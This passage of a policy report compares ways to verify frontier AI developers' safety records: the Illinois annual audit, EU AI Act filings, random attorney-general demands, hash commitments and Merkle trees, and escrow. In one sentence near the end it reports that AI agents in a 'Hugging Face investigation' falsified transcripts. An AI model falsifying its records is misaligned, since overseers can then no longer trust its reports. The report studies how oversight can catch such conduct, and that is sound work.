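But he compared a 4% chance of an audit with certainty, and didn't test the levels in between. If the effect were proportional, raising the chance from 4% to 20% would have reduced missing spending by only about 1.3 percentage points. The actual reduction could be larger, because people may react strongly once an audit seems likely enough to matter, or it could be close to zero. The experiment can't confirm the simple deterrence model's assumption that each extra percentage point of audit probability has the same effect.

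A road also stays where the village built it, so an auditor can dig it up and compare it with the accounts. An auditor could not check a developer's test logs if the developer had deleted them. Village leaders and large companies may also respond differently to the same threat, because a village leader risks his own reputation among neighbours, while a company can treat a $1 million penalty as a cost of doing business.

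### Which of these failures AI developers are likely to repeat

The evidence that unread records tend to be incomplete is fairly good, but it is biased toward failures because record systems that work don't produce scandals. The banks' messages and California's empty list therefore can't show how common such failures are. The food test avoids most of this bias because the inspector general's staff chose the products before they knew how the traces would turn out. Most businesses in that test had incomplete records, usually in minor ways.

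The food test can't show how much of this was due to the lack of review, because it had no comparison group of businesses that the FDA inspected regularly. Olken's experiment did have a comparison group, and it gives good reason to believe that people report more honestly when they expect somebody to check. But it's one experiment in a very different setting, so it's much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

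The most common failure in the food industry was sloppy paperwork, and frontier developers probably won't repeat it. Redacted sentences take up almost no space, and a company with revenue above $500 million can afford to file them properly. An attorney general who asked for the redacted text next year would very likely get it.

The ice manufacturer and JPMorgan cases better show what could go wrong. A developer may comply fully without keeping the useful record because the law doesn't require it, or its staff may discuss a bad test result in an app that doesn't save messages. Officials could read every file that SB 53 requires and still miss both problems. To find them, officials would have to ask which tests the company ran and where its staff discussed the results, then check the answers against a source that the company didn't select.

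## Ways to add regular checking to record keeping

Illinois has already enacted a law that provides for asking such questions every year. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor, who does not need to suspect a violation to read the developer's records. The table lists four other designs that could also bring routine review to records that now go unread.

| Design | Who reads what | When | Where it exists |
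|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An auditor hired by the developer reads unredacted documents and the records behind them | Once a year | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Filing with a regulator | Officials receive full documents and can demand more | At each release | European Union |
| Random demands | An attorney general reads the evidence behind reports drawn by lot | Whenever the office draws a sample | Nowhere yet, though California's attorney general has the power |
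| Published fingerprints and escrow | Nobody, until a dispute or a demand | Fixed at publication, checked later | None of the three state laws requires them |

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The Illinois General Assembly put the audit in Section 10 of the act, alongside the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. It works like this:

1. The developer hires an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
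2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, take no notes and sign a confidentiality agreement.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report also assesses the company's internal controls, names the audit staff, discloses their conflicts of interest and describes the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.
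4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Only the developer and the auditor are certain to see the full report. The act also gives the two state offices access "upon request", but again with redactions, so this adds little to the copy they already receive.

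The act requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section". Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported its critical safety incidents. Latham & Watkins describe the audit more broadly, as covering the act's requirements generally.

However, the redaction rules are in Section 10, and they require developers to keep redacted text for five years. An auditor doing the job properly should therefore ask to see that text. Illinois will be the only one of the three states where someone routinely checks whether the developer still has it.

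#### What the auditor would catch

In the invented biology test, the auditor would read both the redacted sentence, which gives a score of 31 against a threshold of 30, and the published claim that the model was below the threshold. Section 10 also bans false statements, so the contradiction belongs in the auditor's report even if no employee has spoken up.

The auditor could also help somewhat if a company left the score out of its summary and deleted the test results. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed. If it showed that the auditor saw no test logs, readers would know how much weight to give the audit.

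The audit might come too late to support a penalty. If a developer publishes a false claim in March 2028 and receives its audit report the following February, the public might not read about it until March 2029. By then, California's deadline for seeking a penalty under SB 53, which is probably one year, could have passed. The Illinois attorney general could still sue, because the deadline there is two years or more.

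An auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the company's rules are good, so a developer that sets its biological threshold at 39 out of 40 can pass if it follows every step of its framework.

#### Auditors who need their clients

The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. This gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient, even though result-based fees are banned.

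*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested ways to make pollution auditors report more accurately. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

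The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment alone mattered. It is also easier to remeasure a smokestack's emissions than to recheck a judgment about an AI model. Still, Illinois has kept the arrangement that did badly in Gujarat and adopted none of the remedies. It could fix this fairly cheaply by having the emergency management agency assign auditors from a list and collect their fees. The agency already charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the act.

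Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for such laws, argues in its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that reputation is the safeguard, because a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as Enron destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen signed Enron's accounts despite the risk to its reputation. After that collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, required the lead partner to rotate every five years and set up a board to inspect audit firms. The Illinois act has no comparable rules. It bans a financial interest between the auditor and the company it audits without defining "financial interest", and it requires only that an individual auditor's conflicts be disclosed in the report.

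Finding qualified auditors may be the harder problem at first. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* gives an idea of how small the field is. Since working on the report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

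The auditors also lack settled standards. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for developers. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models in its Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, an annual audit that used as much computing would cost about 0.08% of revenue, plus the auditors' fees.

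OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported the Illinois bill, have since signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, under which each company should work with an external auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they will be. A developer probably couldn't use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit. The act lets companies comply with a federal standard instead only if that standard has equivalent rules on both audits and incident reports.

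### California licenses auditors but requires no audit

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that Governor Newsom's office called them the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments. The Transparency Coalition explains that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

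SB 813 covers a more select group, independent verification organizations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an online copy of the act, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. The agency must consider their technical staff, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization, taking into account conflicts of interest, security lapses and "failure to maintain adequate documentation". An organization with poor records could therefore lose its designation, whereas SB 53 doesn't list a developer's missing file among the violations it penalizes.

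But the act expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organizations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive is that an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

The state won't learn much about developers from SB 813 either. Each designated organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. It may redact the report on the same main grounds as a developer if it explains the redactions and retains "the unredacted information for five years". No clause entitles the agency to read the redacted text. SB 813 thus repeats SB 53's arrangement, in which unredacted copies are kept but not read,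 for the organizations that might have read the developers' copies.

SB 813 became milder before it was enacted. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version describes a new state commission and audits that would verify whether an AI system complied with state law. The enacted version gives the work to an existing agency and defines the audits as assessments of internal controls, processes or systems.

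For now, SB 813 is best understood as preparation. Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie argue that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and a supply of vetted auditors would do that. Those auditors would also be available if the legislature later copied the Illinois mandate. Virginia is at an earlier stage. A 2026 law there requires a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, so legislators may have a bill to consider in early 2027.

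Illinois can't wait for California's criteria because its first audits are due the same year the criteria arrive. Most large developers will probably choose their first auditors before California has designated anyone.

### Filing full documents with a regulator

The European Union relies less on auditors and more on officials who receive the documents directly. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

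Article 53 requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An annex lists the contents, which for a model with systemic risk include a detailed description of how the company evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). The company therefore has to create a record of its tests, which none of the three state laws requires.

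Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation or get a court order. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

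If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. SB 53 does not give California's attorney general this power.

#### What the code of practice adds

Companies can keep the documentation the AI Act requires in their own files until the Commission asks for it. The code of practice goes further for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. They give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time they release a model, they send the office a model report covering the model's risks, test results and safeguards. They may redact that report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary.

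Signatories also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing a model, and records of serious incidents for at least five.

In the biology example, the AI Office would have the score of 31, the threshold of 30 and the claim of low risk at about the time of release. A company that left out the score would break its commitments under the code, which requires the results themselves. The report must also include some randomly chosen test inputs and outputs, so an official can check whether the grading looks sensible.

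The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Article 91 applies to any of them that offers a model in the EU, but the Commission has to ask a non-signatory for documents that signatories send automatically.

These European records could help American officials. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential and probably couldn't pass it to a state attorney general. But a subpoena in California can reach any relevant document that the company holds, including its copy of the report it sent to the AI Office. Because of the European code, a signatory's test results are likely to survive for ten years, even though SB 53 would let the company delete them immediately. The code's retention rule may be the most useful one available to California.

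#### What can go wrong with filing

Officials may not read the reports they receive. A model report can run to hundreds of pages, and the companies employ far more people who understand such reports than a regulator can. A Carnegie publication lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California must make early, and full model reports would give officials much more to review.

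A filed report is also the company's own account. Officials who receive a detailed description of a test don't automatically receive all the model's answers, and they can't see results the company omitted unless they ask the right question. Filing makes an omission riskier, because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer to a formal request.

The agency would also have to protect its collection of unredacted biological tests at least as well as the companies do. States would have to pay for this protection or charge developers for it.

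#### New York's office by comparison

New York will have a specialized office within the Department of Financial Services, but it will receive much less than the AI Office does.

| | EU AI Office and Commission | New York's office |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework | Yes, from signatories | No, unless the office makes a rule |
| Test results for each new model | Yes, from signatories | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Partly, through model reports | Yes, by default every three months |
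| Power to demand other documents | Yes, under Article 91 | No express power |
| Power to test the model | Yes, under Article 92 | No express power |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties for false safety claims | The Commission can fine providers | The attorney general must sue |

New York's law is clearer than the EU's rules about models that a company uses only internally, because the EU's rules focus on models offered on the market. The state's office also keeps a register of large frontier developers, who renew their entries every two years.

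*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the three state laws as parts of what looks like a coordinated set, in which California supplies transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. It concludes that together they move American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The comparison may be right about the range of subjects, but it overstates access to evidence. No official in any of the three states receives the full text of a transparency report, so the New York office can't use its expertise to review the full reports.

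To try to narrow the gap, the office could use its rulemaking power to require each large developer to file an unredacted transparency report at release. A developer might argue that the legislature rejected this requirement when it removed the original act's access clause, but the rule would at least test how much power the office has.

### Random demands by an attorney general

An attorney general could ask for the evidence behind a few reports chosen at random. This would provide some of the benefit of filing without requiring the office to store every developer's secrets. California's attorney general can already do this, because the office doesn't need to suspect a violation to issue a subpoena.

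Suppose the large frontier developers publish 60 transparency reports in a year. The office numbers them and draws 12 in public, perhaps with a lottery machine, so that no company can claim the attorney general singled it out. It then asks each selected company for the text it redacted, the records behind one safety claim, and a person who can explain those records.

Each report has a 20% chance (12 in 60) of being selected. A single false claim would probably be missed in any one year, but its author couldn't count on that. Unlike an audit, the draw would let an official read the text without further redactions, except where the company won an objection in court.

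#### How many files to draw

Sampling is better at finding a habit than at finding one bad report. Suppose a developer has thousands of test logs, 10% of which are missing, and an official asks for some at random. The chance that any one of them exists is 0.9. If the official asks for *n* logs, the chance that the company can produce them all is about 0.9^*n*. To have at least a 95% chance of discovering the problem, the official needs

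0.9^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4.

Twenty-nine logs are enough. The same calculation gives the sample for other rates:

| Share of logs missing | Logs needed for a 95% chance of hitting at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of a large collection barely affects the sample needed, so a company with a million logs needs no bigger sample than one with ten thousand. The official can draw a smaller sample from a small collection. If 6 of 60 reports lacked their supporting records, a sample of 23 would be enough, because each intact report the official draws raises the share of reports without records among those left.

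If the company produces all 29 logs, the official can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of all the logs are missing, but not that the company has kept every one.

Sampling works only if the official has a full list to draw from. Transparency reports are public, and each redaction leaves a mark, so an official can list those without the company's help. No such list exists for test logs. If the company draws up the list itself, it can leave out tests it doesn't want checked, and the sample will show no problems. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' message board gave METR an independent list. A state could require each transparency report to give the number of test runs and an identifier for each.

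#### What random demands would cost

METR's investigation gives a rough idea of how much work reviews would take. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, or 18 working days if all three attended throughout. Twelve reviews on that scale would take 216 working days on site, about a year's work for one full-time investigator, plus time for analysis and writing. Most reviews would be simpler than reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents, but legal disputes could easily add more work than this would save.

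The checks would also burden companies, including those that have done nothing wrong. Limiting how often the office may draw the same developer would reduce this burden, as would a standard list of documents that companies could prepare in advance.

The programme could also fail through neglect or delay. An attorney general with many other duties may announce it, carry out one round of checks and then move the staff to a more urgent case. A company may contest every demand, so a check that should take a month takes a year. In New York, where choosing a report at random might not justify a subpoena, a written plan that treats all developers alike should strengthen the state's position.

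Better staffing also can't fix the fact that a missing test log usually isn't a violation. The legislature could still use random demands to learn how many companies keep their logs, which nobody outside the industry currently knows. That would be a good reason to try one round before writing a new rule.

### Fingerprints that expose later changes

An official who finally reads a file also needs to know that it is the same file the company had at publication. A hash commitment can establish this at almost no cost. A hash function is a calculation that turns any file into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters, and a tiny change in the file produces a completely different code:

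| Text | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 code |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

The only difference is the full stop. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the code to an unknown document, or to write a second document with the same code.

A developer could calculate the code for its unredacted transparency report and print it in the public version. An official who obtained the full report five years later would run the same calculation. If the codes matched, the developer couldn't have altered the report. The developer should also send the code to a state agency at publication, so that the developer can't quietly replace the one on its website.

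#### Covering a single redaction

Checking a code for the whole document requires the whole document, so the code would be useless if a judge ordered the company to disclose only the sentence about the 40 questions. The company could instead print a separate code beside each black bar.

A short passage is easy to guess, however. Someone who suspected the wording of the redacted sentence could try every possible score and threshold from 0 to 40. A laptop could calculate the codes for all 41 × 41 = 1,681 versions in well under a second, and the matching code would reveal the actual score and threshold.

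The solution is to add a long random string before calculating the code:

published code = SHA-256(random string + redacted passage).

The company keeps the random string with the passage. Outsiders can't guess the string, so they can't use the published code to test guesses about the score. When an official demands the passage, the company hands over both, and the official checks them against the code without seeing any other redacted text.

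The same method can cover thousands of test logs with one published code. The developer calculates a code for each log, joins the codes in pairs, calculates a code for each pair, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. With 1,024 logs, the pairing takes ten rounds, so the developer can prove that a particular log belonged to the collection by showing that log and ten codes from the tree.

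This would also fix the main weakness of random demands. If a developer published the final code and the number of logs at release, an official could pick a log at random, such as log 617, and ask for it. The developer couldn't claim the log had never existed or replace it with a more flattering one.

The method would also help with the dispute over the biology test's answer key. If the company had published a code for the key at release, an official could tell whether the corrected key was already in use or someone had changed it after the subpoena arrived.

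#### What a matching code doesn't prove

A matching code shows that the document hasn't changed, but not that it was true or complete in the first place. If the company wrote 28 when the model had scored 31, the code would still match. It would also match if the company ran the test three times and left out the two worst runs before calculating the final code.

A company could reduce this problem by publishing some codes before it runs the test, to commit itself to the questions, the answer key and the number of attempts. This would make it harder to adjust the rules after seeing the score, although the company could still run the test secretly before publishing them.

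Logs of AI agents need codes as soon as the logs are created. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified transcripts, so a code calculated the next day would only have preserved the fakes. The recording system would have to calculate codes as the agents acted, on a computer the agents couldn't reach.

The company must also keep the exact file, because nobody can rebuild a deleted report from its 64-character code. Even saving a document again in a newer program can change its code and make an honest company look guilty.

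### Leaving a copy with someone else

Escrow addresses the risk that a developer deletes a file. The developer deposits a copy with an independent company, which releases it only on agreed conditions. Software buyers already use escrow to make sure they can get a program's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt.

For safety records, the conditions might be a court order, an enforceable subpoena or the developer's closure. The closure condition would cover a start-up that shuts down before its five-year retention period ends. A deposit would also weaken the incentive to destroy a damaging record, since the deposited copy would survive.

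Encrypting the deposit would prevent a thief who broke into the escrow company from reading it. But if only the developer had the key, it could make the copy useless by losing the key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits a key into parts so that, for example, any two of three holders can open the file together. The developer, the escrow company and a court officer could each hold one part. The other two could then open the file if the developer refused, and no holder could read it alone.

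Storing text and test logs is cheap, and the fee would be trivial for a large frontier developer. The greater drawback is the risk of having a second copy of dangerous information, which is a reason to deposit records of biological tests only in encrypted form.

An escrow company normally doesn't know whether a deposit is complete and current. A developer could hand over an empty file, an old draft or a report without its test logs, and nobody would notice until an official opened it. The escrow company can catch some of these problems by calculating the code of the file it receives and comparing it with the published code before anyone encrypts the file. Someone with technical knowledge has to open a few deposits to check whether the logs are all there.

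### Which design a legislature might accept

Developers and their allies can object that each of these checks adds paperwork to laws that are barely in force. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing detailed safety standards into a statute but a weaker one against checking, since an auditor or a hash commitment can test a company's claims without the state deciding how a safe model should behave.

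*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from which SB 53's supporters took the phrase "trust but verify", pairs trust in developers with verification. On that view, a transparency law is incomplete unless someone reads the documents it requires.

Recent history suggests that legislators prefer modest steps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis covering events through June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. Audits fit that pattern reasonably well now that six technology companies have endorsed them in the White House accord. A requirement to file unredacted reports would be harder to pass in the United States, although several of the same companies already send such reports to the EU.

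Hash commitments might meet the least resistance, because they reveal nothing about the redacted text and cost almost nothing to produce. A developer could start publishing them next to its redactions right away.
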